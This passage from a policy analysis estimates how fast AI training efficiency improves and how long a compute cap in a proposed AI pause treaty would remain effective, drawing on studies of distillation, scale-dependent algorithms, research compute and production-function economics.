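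The way the estimates treat post-training can make them too low or too high. The 2024 study left it out, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, so both miss part of the recent progress. The higher estimates include the benefits of post-training but usually not its compute. Scher thinks this missing compute is less than a tenth of the pre-training compute for most models in his data, though he names Grok 4 as one that used a lot of post-training compute.

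For many leading models, even the pre-training compute is a guess, because the companies do not publish it. Mertens and colleagues used a third-party website's estimates for some models, including one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times the largest training run known to Epoch AI. When they repeated their analysis without these estimates, they still found that compute was the main driver of progress at the frontier. Scher left out models without reasonably good compute figures. He concedes that this may have made some of his slopes too steep, because OpenAI's o1, one of the omitted models, probably reached Grok 3's level first and perhaps with less compute.

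The estimated rate also depends on which models are compared, because efficiency varies widely between them. Scher uses the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so underestimating a model's compute can create a false record, while overestimating it usually just drops the model from the analysis. In an early version, a couple of wrong database entries pushed his rate to about 200x. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues got 6x a year when they followed the most capable models and 9x when they followed those with the best methods for their compute. Mertens and colleagues found that, within a company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

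Ho's statistical models assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: the 8-month halving from the 2024 study (about 3x a year), Amodei's 2025 figure of about 4x a year, and a rate of about 3x a year that other researchers derived from falling prices for AI use. Their agreement supports 3x less strongly than it appears to, because Amodei's figure is a guess and prices reflect the cost of running models, which can fall without any change in the cost of training them.

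The uncertainty matters for other forecasts too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used simulations to test whether AI systems doing AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without any growth in compute. This happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. He concludes that better measurement of efficiency progress would do more than anything else to settle the question.

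### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress indicates how soon a small company or a criminal group could afford to train a model with an existing capability. Frontier progress, the rise in the best capability attainable with a fixed amount of compute, indicates whether a developer under a cap can reach a new capability. If no existing model has reached the danger level, frontier progress determines how long the cap can keep developers from reaching it.

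Frontier progress is harder to measure than catch-up progress, which requires only release dates, scores and compute figures. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing how good a 2012 model would have been if trained with today's compute. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers train small models and extrapolate, or compare models of different sizes, as Ho and colleagues did with the LLaMA families.

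The evidence suggests that frontier progress is slower. In the data Mertens and colleagues collected, the training compute needed to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Of the major developers' models at that level, the one trained with the least compute in January 2023 was Google's Flan UL2, with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4.

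At the frontier, most of the improvement came from growth in compute. The best score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, and the growth in compute was enough to explain the whole rise. If only shared methods had improved, a model with Llama 2's compute would have scored about 47%, according to Mertens and colleagues' equation. They conclude that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. Their data are least informative about reasoning models, though, and when they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

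The Rosetta Stone paper gives better methods a larger role. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that the models would still have improved by about 0.3 units a year if compute had been held constant. That is a little over half the total, close to the 53% calculated earlier for a freeze at 6x a year. Their estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so a freeze could remove most of the progress or hardly any of it.

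Catch-up is likely to be faster because followers can learn from leaders. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger one, BERT, but took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Followers can also read about methods that work, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable.

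Distillation may not explain the whole difference, however. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis, but the results were similar when they included them in an appendix. This is weak evidence, because companies often do not say whether they have distilled a model. Scher also suggests that better methods might be worth more at the frontier, because if returns to extra compute diminish rapidly there, a developer would need an enormous budget to make progress without better methods. He is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

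### How much followers depend on a leader

American and Chinese laboratories are a real example of leaders and followers. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese laboratories were 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compared public release dates and found an average gap of about seven months. The second relies on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from experiments in which DeepSeek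 distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months.

The 13-month figure was calculated, since nobody has seen Chinese laboratories work without American models to learn from. It fits the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. If compute grows by 5x a year and efficiency by 3x, a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 12 months. If efficiency grew by 16x a year, the same advantage would give a lead of less than 8 months, because every laboratory would make the same progress in less time.

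ChinaTalk thinks the true benefit of following American companies is somewhat larger than 6.5 months. Chinese companies can buy specialised training data for a fraction of what American companies paid a few months earlier, and they also learn from published research, gossip and theft. Release dates may also hide some of the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, and ChinaTalk would add two months for this.

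One objection is that Chinese companies may be better at saving compute because they have had to be. ChinaTalk is unconvinced, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries also help American companies. Anthropic's new safeguards may soon provide a better test. The company says early evidence suggests they have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%. If that reduction holds up and the gap does not widen, distillation probably matters less than IFP thinks.

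By IFP's figures, distillation lets followers close half of the leader's lead, which is equivalent to having about four times the compute. Followers keep this advantage only while the leader keeps advancing. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. In a worldwide pause, the leaders would stop too, so followers would have no new frontier models to learn from.

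### Which rates to use for a pause

For a capability that some model already has, 10x to 20x a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. The low end is the median that Ho and colleagues found using the same direct method as Scher, and the high end is Scher's overall estimate. A rate of 60x a year is worth including only as a pessimistic case.

For a danger level that no model has reached, 3x to 10x is easier to defend, with 6x as the middle case. The studies of text prediction and MMLU-Pro support the low end. The middle case is the Rosetta Stone paper's central estimate, which excludes distilled models, and the high end is Ho's guess after allowing for post-training. A cautious government should also consider 20x, because the LLaMA 3.1 models imply it and nobody has explained why they differ from the other two families.

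The distinction greatly affects how long the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would last. Suppose that matching Grok 4 takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the pause begins. If efficiency improves 10x to 20x a year, the formula for the life of a cap implies that a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after two to three years. If reaching the danger level takes ten times as much compute as Grok 4, the cap lasts 7.8 years at 3x a year, 4.8 years at 6x and 3.7 years at 10x.

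## Whether the gains depend on large training runs

Most estimates of progress in algorithmic efficiency come from years when developers kept increasing the compute used to train their largest models. If some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, part of the measured progress came from using existing methods at a larger scale. Developers under a cap would not get those gains, so the cap would stay effective for longer than the estimates imply.

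### Parallel and diverging curves

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. Other methods save the same factor at any size. Suppose that a model's avoidable error (the part that more training could remove) falls with training compute C as follows:

older method: error = A × C^(−a)

newer method: error = B × C^(−b)

On a graph with logarithmic axes these are straight lines with slopes set by a and b. If a and b are equal, the lines are parallel and the newer method always saves the same factor. If b is larger, the lines move apart as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows how much less compute the newer method needs to match an older-method run of size C:

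gain = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured a slope of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, one of the older designs that it replaced. The exponent 1 − a/b is then 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. The table starts from the gain they measured in very small runs and assumes that both lines stay straight.

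| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 8x |
| 10^20 | 9 × 10^17 | 110x |
| 10^24 | 7 × 10^20 | 1,500x |

A developer who adopted the transformer and then invented nothing would still appear to make algorithmic progress, as long as its training runs kept growing. If compute grew by 4.2x a year, the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the developer's gain over the LSTM would rise by about 1.5x a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay the same.

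### The MIT experiments

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions made up the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the years up to 2023. They began with ablations, swapping one part of a model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million weights.

Most of the newer parts saved little computing power. A better way of encoding word order reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (a simple function applied inside each layer) by 1.17, and a different schedule for the size of the training steps by less than 1.05. Moving the operation that rescales the network's internal signals saved the most, a factor of 1.87.

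The savings from individual changes also did not multiply. Multiplying the savings from four changes made since the original transformer gives 3.55x, but reverting all four at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. Even with published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain stayed below 100x.

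They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. A modern transformer and one with the four changes reverted had almost the same slope, but the LSTM's was much flatter. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x within the range of the experiments. Extrapolated to the largest training budgets of each year, it was about 77x for 2017 and 352x for 2023.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Until 2022 they followed a rule that made networks too large for the amount of text. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, matters most in very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues put its benefit at 3.7x for 2023 budgets, a figure they calculated from scaling laws and did not test.

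The methods they counted produce a total gain of 3,360x, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. All the scale-independent methods together contribute only about 2.6x. The 3,360x total leaves a factor of 6.5 in the earlier estimate unexplained, which might reflect better data or many small inventions. Under other assumptions, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x, so the unexplained factor could be as large as 45 or disappear.

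The transformer probably does scale better than the LSTM, since an earlier study of speech models found the same, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in slope. If the LSTM's slope were 0.072 instead of 0.067, the calculated gain at the 2023 budget would fall by more than half. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better settings might have improved the LSTM, because they found little earlier work on how to scale one. They measured only text prediction, which leaves out what post-training adds.

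### Progress in small runs

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the MIT paper to estimate progress at a fixed compute budget. In that version, efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew with the frontier, but only 155x at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed budget, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew about 1.9x a year, compared with every 8 months, or nearly 3x a year, in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

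Even this slower progress comes mostly from the transformer. Forethought puts the transformer's gain at 28x in runs of about 10^17 FLOP, and it would be somewhat larger at 10^18. Dividing the total gain of 155x by 28 leaves about 5.5x over eight years, or 1.24x a year, for everything else.

That remainder is probably too low, because the MIT team did not test better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of transformer recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, they found an efficiency gain of 12x from newer data and 3.7x from newer recipes. Going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency by 1.57x a year. At that rate, a margin of 100 would last about ten years, compared with 4.2 years at 3x a year.

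A rough check by Steven Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar rate. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a project called nanochat can now train a model for $73 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6 and better use of the hardware a factor of 2.5. That leaves a factor of 40 from better data and learning algorithms, or 1.7x a year.

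Some methods clearly help small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several with nanoGPT, a simple program for training small language models. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the same error. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

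| Method | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (rescales internal signals) | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (compares fewer pairs of words) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

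Sanderson and colleagues class the first three methods as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it. They conclude that limits on hardware may slow progress but cannot stop it. But the combined gain was about 3.5x in the smaller model and fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The drop may be partly noise, since the runs stopped at about a twelfth of the length needed for full training. The experiment also used existing methods, so it is weak evidence about how often researchers would find new ones.

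Whether a better algorithm helps a developer depends on the type of limit. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes while saving essentially no FLOP, so it would help a developer who had too few chips, but not one who had reached a cap on training FLOP.

### How much this protects a cap

Forethought applies its argument to the MIRI draft, which assumes a gain of 3x a year. If most of that gain depended on increasingly large training runs, a hard cap would work better than the drafters expect, and there would be less need to restrict research. Gundlach and colleagues also think regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

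This would be a strong argument for a cap of 10^18 FLOP, but the MIRI cap is a million times higher than that and 100,000 times larger than the biggest runs by Patel and Han. Developers already use the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and reasoning methods in runs below 10^24 FLOP, including the one that produced Qwen3-30B-A3B, and they could keep using those methods under a cap.

The best evidence about budgets near the cap is Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI trained both with roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so larger runs cannot explain the improvement of 2x to 5x a year, though distillation might explain some of it. With a margin of 500, the cap would last nine years at 2x and just under four at 5x, compared with almost fourteen at the 1.57x measured in small runs. Scale dependence therefore favors the low end of the 3x to 10x range for the MIRI cap, but it does not justify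 assuming that progress would be as slow as it is at 10^19 FLOP.

Estimates that follow a fixed score over time, as Scher's do, are also less exposed to this problem because the later models they compare use less compute than the earlier ones. Growth in training runs therefore cannot directly inflate the result. Epoch AI adds that models improved during the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely cause.

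If future methods depend on scale, a very low cap would limit their gains much more than a freeze at today's largest run size would. Suppose that researchers discover a method as scale-dependent as the transformer, and that it saves 10x on a model that would otherwise take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4 did. By the formula above, the method would save only 2.2x on a run at the MIRI cap, but more than 10x on a run at today's largest size. At 10^21 FLOP, the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals, it would do worse than the old method.

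Even so, the margin can shrink faster than the permitted models improve. In this example, matching Grok 4 now takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the MIRI cap's margin for that capability has dropped from a factor of 500 to a factor of 50. A government that judged the remaining margin by the quality of the permitted models would overestimate it.

Nobody knows how many recent methods behave like this. The MIT paper counts mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights at a time, as a constant gain of 2x. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one putting it at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20x at 10^20. Reinforcement learning may also need a fairly capable model to start from, because it can only strengthen behavior that already sometimes succeeds. No study has measured how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale.

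### If researchers looked for small-run methods

One reply is that past research reflects past incentives. The richest companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had little reason to perfect methods that only helped small runs. A cap would give them a reason to do so. Sanderson and colleagues expect research to move towards compute-independent methods if the supply of hardware stops growing.

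Better data is the most promising source of gains that don't need large training runs. Patel and Han argue that a small model has little capacity to waste, so careful selection of its training text matters more than it does for a large one. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but became harmful when there was enough compute. A cap would make data selection more valuable. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting within a fixed stock of text are limited. They did not test text written by experts or by other models, which might extend that stock.

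Universities and small companies have always had small budgets and good reasons to make the most of them. Much of what they found is public and was already available for the recipes behind the 1.57x rate. A pause would bring many more researchers to this work from the largest companies, which might raise that rate considerably. To reach 3x a year, they would have to make small-run progress about 2.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. That is possible, but a lot to expect from a change of focus alone, especially if researchers gradually use up the methods that work at a fixed budget.

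Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, so a cap on compute would end this source of progress. It admits that past progress is therefore a poorer guide to future progress, since the methods available at one scale may be much better or worse than those at another. A proposal called *AI 2040* would restrict research to slow algorithmic progress, while letting training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Forethought thinks this would be hard for the same reason, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer, for example, would beat an LSTM by a huge factor at today's scale, so researchers would easily notice it if it had not already been discovered.

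## How far a cap would slow algorithmic research

Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms as well as to use them. To test an idea, they usually train one or more models with it and compare the results with the existing method's. A pause might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, depending on what governments limit. A cap on the size of training runs would still allow small experiments, and would free the chips that would have trained the next flagship model for more of them. A limit on total research compute would leave researchers with less computing power for experiments.

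### The chips that a training cap would free

The final training run of a model uses only a small part of a company's research and development budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that about $500 million of it paid for the final training runs of models the company released or announced. The rest went to experiments, trial runs, machine-written training data and models that nobody outside the company saw. The $5 billion total comes from figures OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the end of that year.

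*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column of the table shows the calculated growth in experiment spending if a cap ended all final runs and the company moved that money to experiments.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Possible rise in experiment spending |
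|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of the actual FLOP because they keep chips busier than experiments do. The gain could also be larger because some experiments were big enough to break a low cap, and their chips would become available for smaller tests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the experiment budget goes to runs of that size.

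Even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the industry's ordinary growth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A training cap does not forbid such growth, but it might discourage it, since a company that cannot sell better models has less reason to buy chips. However, companies also buy chips to serve existing customers.

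### What 36 past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how much compute algorithmic research takes. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from the models' predecessors. He chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. By starting from methods that developers used, he avoided counting widely cited papers that made little practical difference.

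For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, including the tests in which its inventors removed one part at a time. Eight H100s running at half their rated speed could repeat this work in under three hours. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the same H100s could do in two days.

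Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not need to train a model to check that it would still learn. Some still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, took hardly any FLOP, but its inventors tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

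Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted within various compute limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips per developer. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

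His limits are stricter than a training cap. They apply to a researcher's total operations over some period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, so many small experiments could together exceed them even if each was legal under a training cap. The whole transformer project used 25,000 times less compute than the MIRI draft allows for one model. Eight H100s are half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring.

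The count may still understate how much computing power research needs. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, which may use a large share of that computing power. They also leave out later work by other teams, who often have to show that a method still helps in much larger models before anyone will use it in an expensive training run. Barnett could not include the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he left out post-training.

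On the other hand, these researchers had little reason to save compute. Under a tight limit they would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones early, or let their chips run longer. Barnett notes that even doubling the effective limit would have changed his results little, because the innovations' compute requirements span such a wide range. Researchers would probably also choose different problems and look for methods that need little compute to test.

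The count also treats all innovations as equally important. If half of them had been impossible, the loss in efficiency could have been much more or much less than half. The transformer alone probably mattered more than most of the others combined, and it took little compute to develop. Many of the innovations that took negligible FLOP to develop, like FlashAttention, save time rather than FLOP, so they let researchers run more experiments in a week but do not directly weaken a training cap. Barnett suggests weighting each innovation by its efficiency gain, which nobody has yet done for the whole list.

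The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has also been rising. Among innovations that used a measurable amount, the FLOP used grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14x a year. Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3x a year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting better chips. If these trends continue to 2028, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress.

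That projection may exceed the minimum compute that research requires. Researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, and Barnett found that projects with faster hardware also used more FLOP. Tests also grow because the models researchers want to improve keep growing. A fixed cap would stop the growth of permitted models, which would remove one reason for larger tests. Henry Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key question is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. This matters less for developers who can only train up to the cap, because they can test an idea at the full size at which they will use it.

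### Compute and labour in research

The case that a lack of compute would hold research back relies more on economics than on the history of particular inventions. Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to results. For algorithms it can take the form

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is research compute and L is research labour. The function F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and λ is less than 1 if people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant.

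The important question for a pause is how well labour can make up for missing compute inside F. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one holds everything back. Above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If compute and labour matter equally at the start, a common form is

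F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, so F is 1, and then loses nine-tenths of its compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort falls to

F = 1 / (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 0.18

With an elasticity of 2, the same loss leaves 0.43. The table gives the results for other cases.

| Elasticity | A tenth of the compute | A hundredth of the compute | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
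|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 2% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 24% | 4% | 2.4x | 5.7x |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 3.2x | no limit |
| 2 | 43% | 30% | 4.3x | no limit |

Most of the debate about elasticity concerns the last column, because people want to know whether millions of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The first two columns are more relevant to a pause enforced on human researchers. If compute is cut tenfold, research effort falls to between a fifth and two-fifths across the whole range of elasticities, so governments could expect a large slowdown without knowing the elasticity. The effect of a hundredfold cut depends heavily on the elasticity.

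### Attempts to measure the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI companies. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that if compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, then compute is probably a good substitute for labour.

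The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, and companies switched heavily towards compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

They then tried a version that counted near-frontier experiments as the useful input, meaning tests whose size is proportional to the largest models of the day. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. Companies still kept spending a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

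The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction does not affect their elasticity estimates, but changes in it over time would, and they warn that such changes could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

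However, the version that makes compute look indispensable also implies that a training cap would allow more experiments. If experiments must be sized in proportion to the largest model, a lower limit on that model reduces the compute each experiment needs. Cutting the largest run from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would let the same chips run 500 times as many experiments. Research would not become 500 times faster, because the staff could not design and interpret that many, but it would hardly be short of compute. A limit on total research compute would not have this effect.

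Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), published before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, argues against a severe bottleneck. It responds to Epoch AI, which had cited American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make it only about six times faster with today's chips.

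Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Researchers can often replace a large experiment with several small ones, design it better, or stop it early, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Most economic estimates also measure how firms adjust over short periods, and estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, when firms have had time to reorganise. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more tests at a given level of capability without more chips.

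His most interesting argument concerns near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments that the supply could support fell considerably. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is decent evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck view, in which only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence that compute as a whole matters little, because total research compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly and may have made up for the loss.

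Forethought settles on a range for ρ between −0.2 and 0, or an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Using this range instead of estimates from manufacturing greatly changes predictions of how fast AI systems could push research forward. It changes the predicted effect of a pause only slightly, because a tenfold cut in compute would still reduce research effort to about 28% to 32% of its former level.

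Forecasters and laboratory staff have also guessed directly at how compute affects research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI systems might automate AI research, treats the shortage of experiment compute as the main constraint once coding is automated. Drawing on interviews and surveys, the modellers estimate that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort, so a tenth of the compute would leave about 40% of the effort. By the same rule, the chips freed by ending final training runs would raise research effort by only 4% to 11%, while tripling experiment compute would raise it by 55%.

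Ho and Whitfill give compute a larger weight in research, about two-thirds, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). At that weight, a tenfold cut in compute would leave about 21% of the research effort. They would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the results. This would be expensive, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could start by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

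### The forecast for a compute slowdown

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues leaves labour out of the production function, so that experiment compute, E, is the only input. If E grows at a steady rate for long enough, then

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

One analysis assumes that training and experiment compute grow together, as both did while AI companies expanded. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves both algorithmic progress and the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

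To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, much as the Rosetta Stone paper did with the LLaMA models. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizons in both families lay close to straight lines with similar slopes when plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, across about four orders of magnitude. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text for their size.

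This evidence supports the part of the model that turns compute into capability. It does not test whether compute produces better algorithms, the assumption that matters for a pause. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families and the largest models fell slightly below the line.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The delays are longest for the most demanding abilities because developers reach those later, after more years of slow growth. Month-long tasks are delayed by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. The largest models in the test show hints of diminishing returns from extra compute. If returns do diminish, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two.

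Adding labour back in changes the estimate little. If compute growth halved while OpenAI kept hiring at its usual pace, the growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

A training cap would not have the same effect, because the formula above includes experiment compute but not training compute. In this model, algorithmic progress would not slow if companies kept tripling their experiments under the cap.

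### The slowdown from each kind of limit

Ho and Whitfill estimate that a leading laboratory's compute grows about 3.7x a year, its labour 2.3x, and its algorithmic efficiency 3x. With two-thirds of the production function's weight on compute, labour accounts for about a quarter of the growth in research effort. By this rough calculation, if compute stopped growing but hiring continued, algorithmic progress would gradually slow to a quarter of its former speed on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.3x a year. If hiring stopped too, progress would keep slowing indefinitely.

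How quickly this happens depends on β, which nobody has measured separately. The same figures imply that β is about equal to λ, and λ is at most 1, so the table uses values from 0.25 to 1. It shows how many years a margin of 100 would last if efficiency were improving by 3x a year when the pause began. The last row uses the AI Futures estimate that a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the research effort.

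| Limit | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap only, with experiments and staff growing as before | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Research compute frozen, staff still growing | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12 |
| Research compute and staff both frozen | 7.9 | 16 | 90 |
| Research compute cut to a tenth and frozen, staff still growing | 13 | 14 | 15 |

A training cap alone would probably leave research at roughly 80% to 110% of its former speed. No study has estimated this, so the range is a judgement from the evidence above. The upper end allows for the freed chips, and the lower end for the loss of large tests and for companies cutting their research budgets when they can't build bigger models. At those speeds, a margin of 100 would last between 3.8 and 5.2 years, so treaty drafters should not count on a training cap to slow the research that undermines it.

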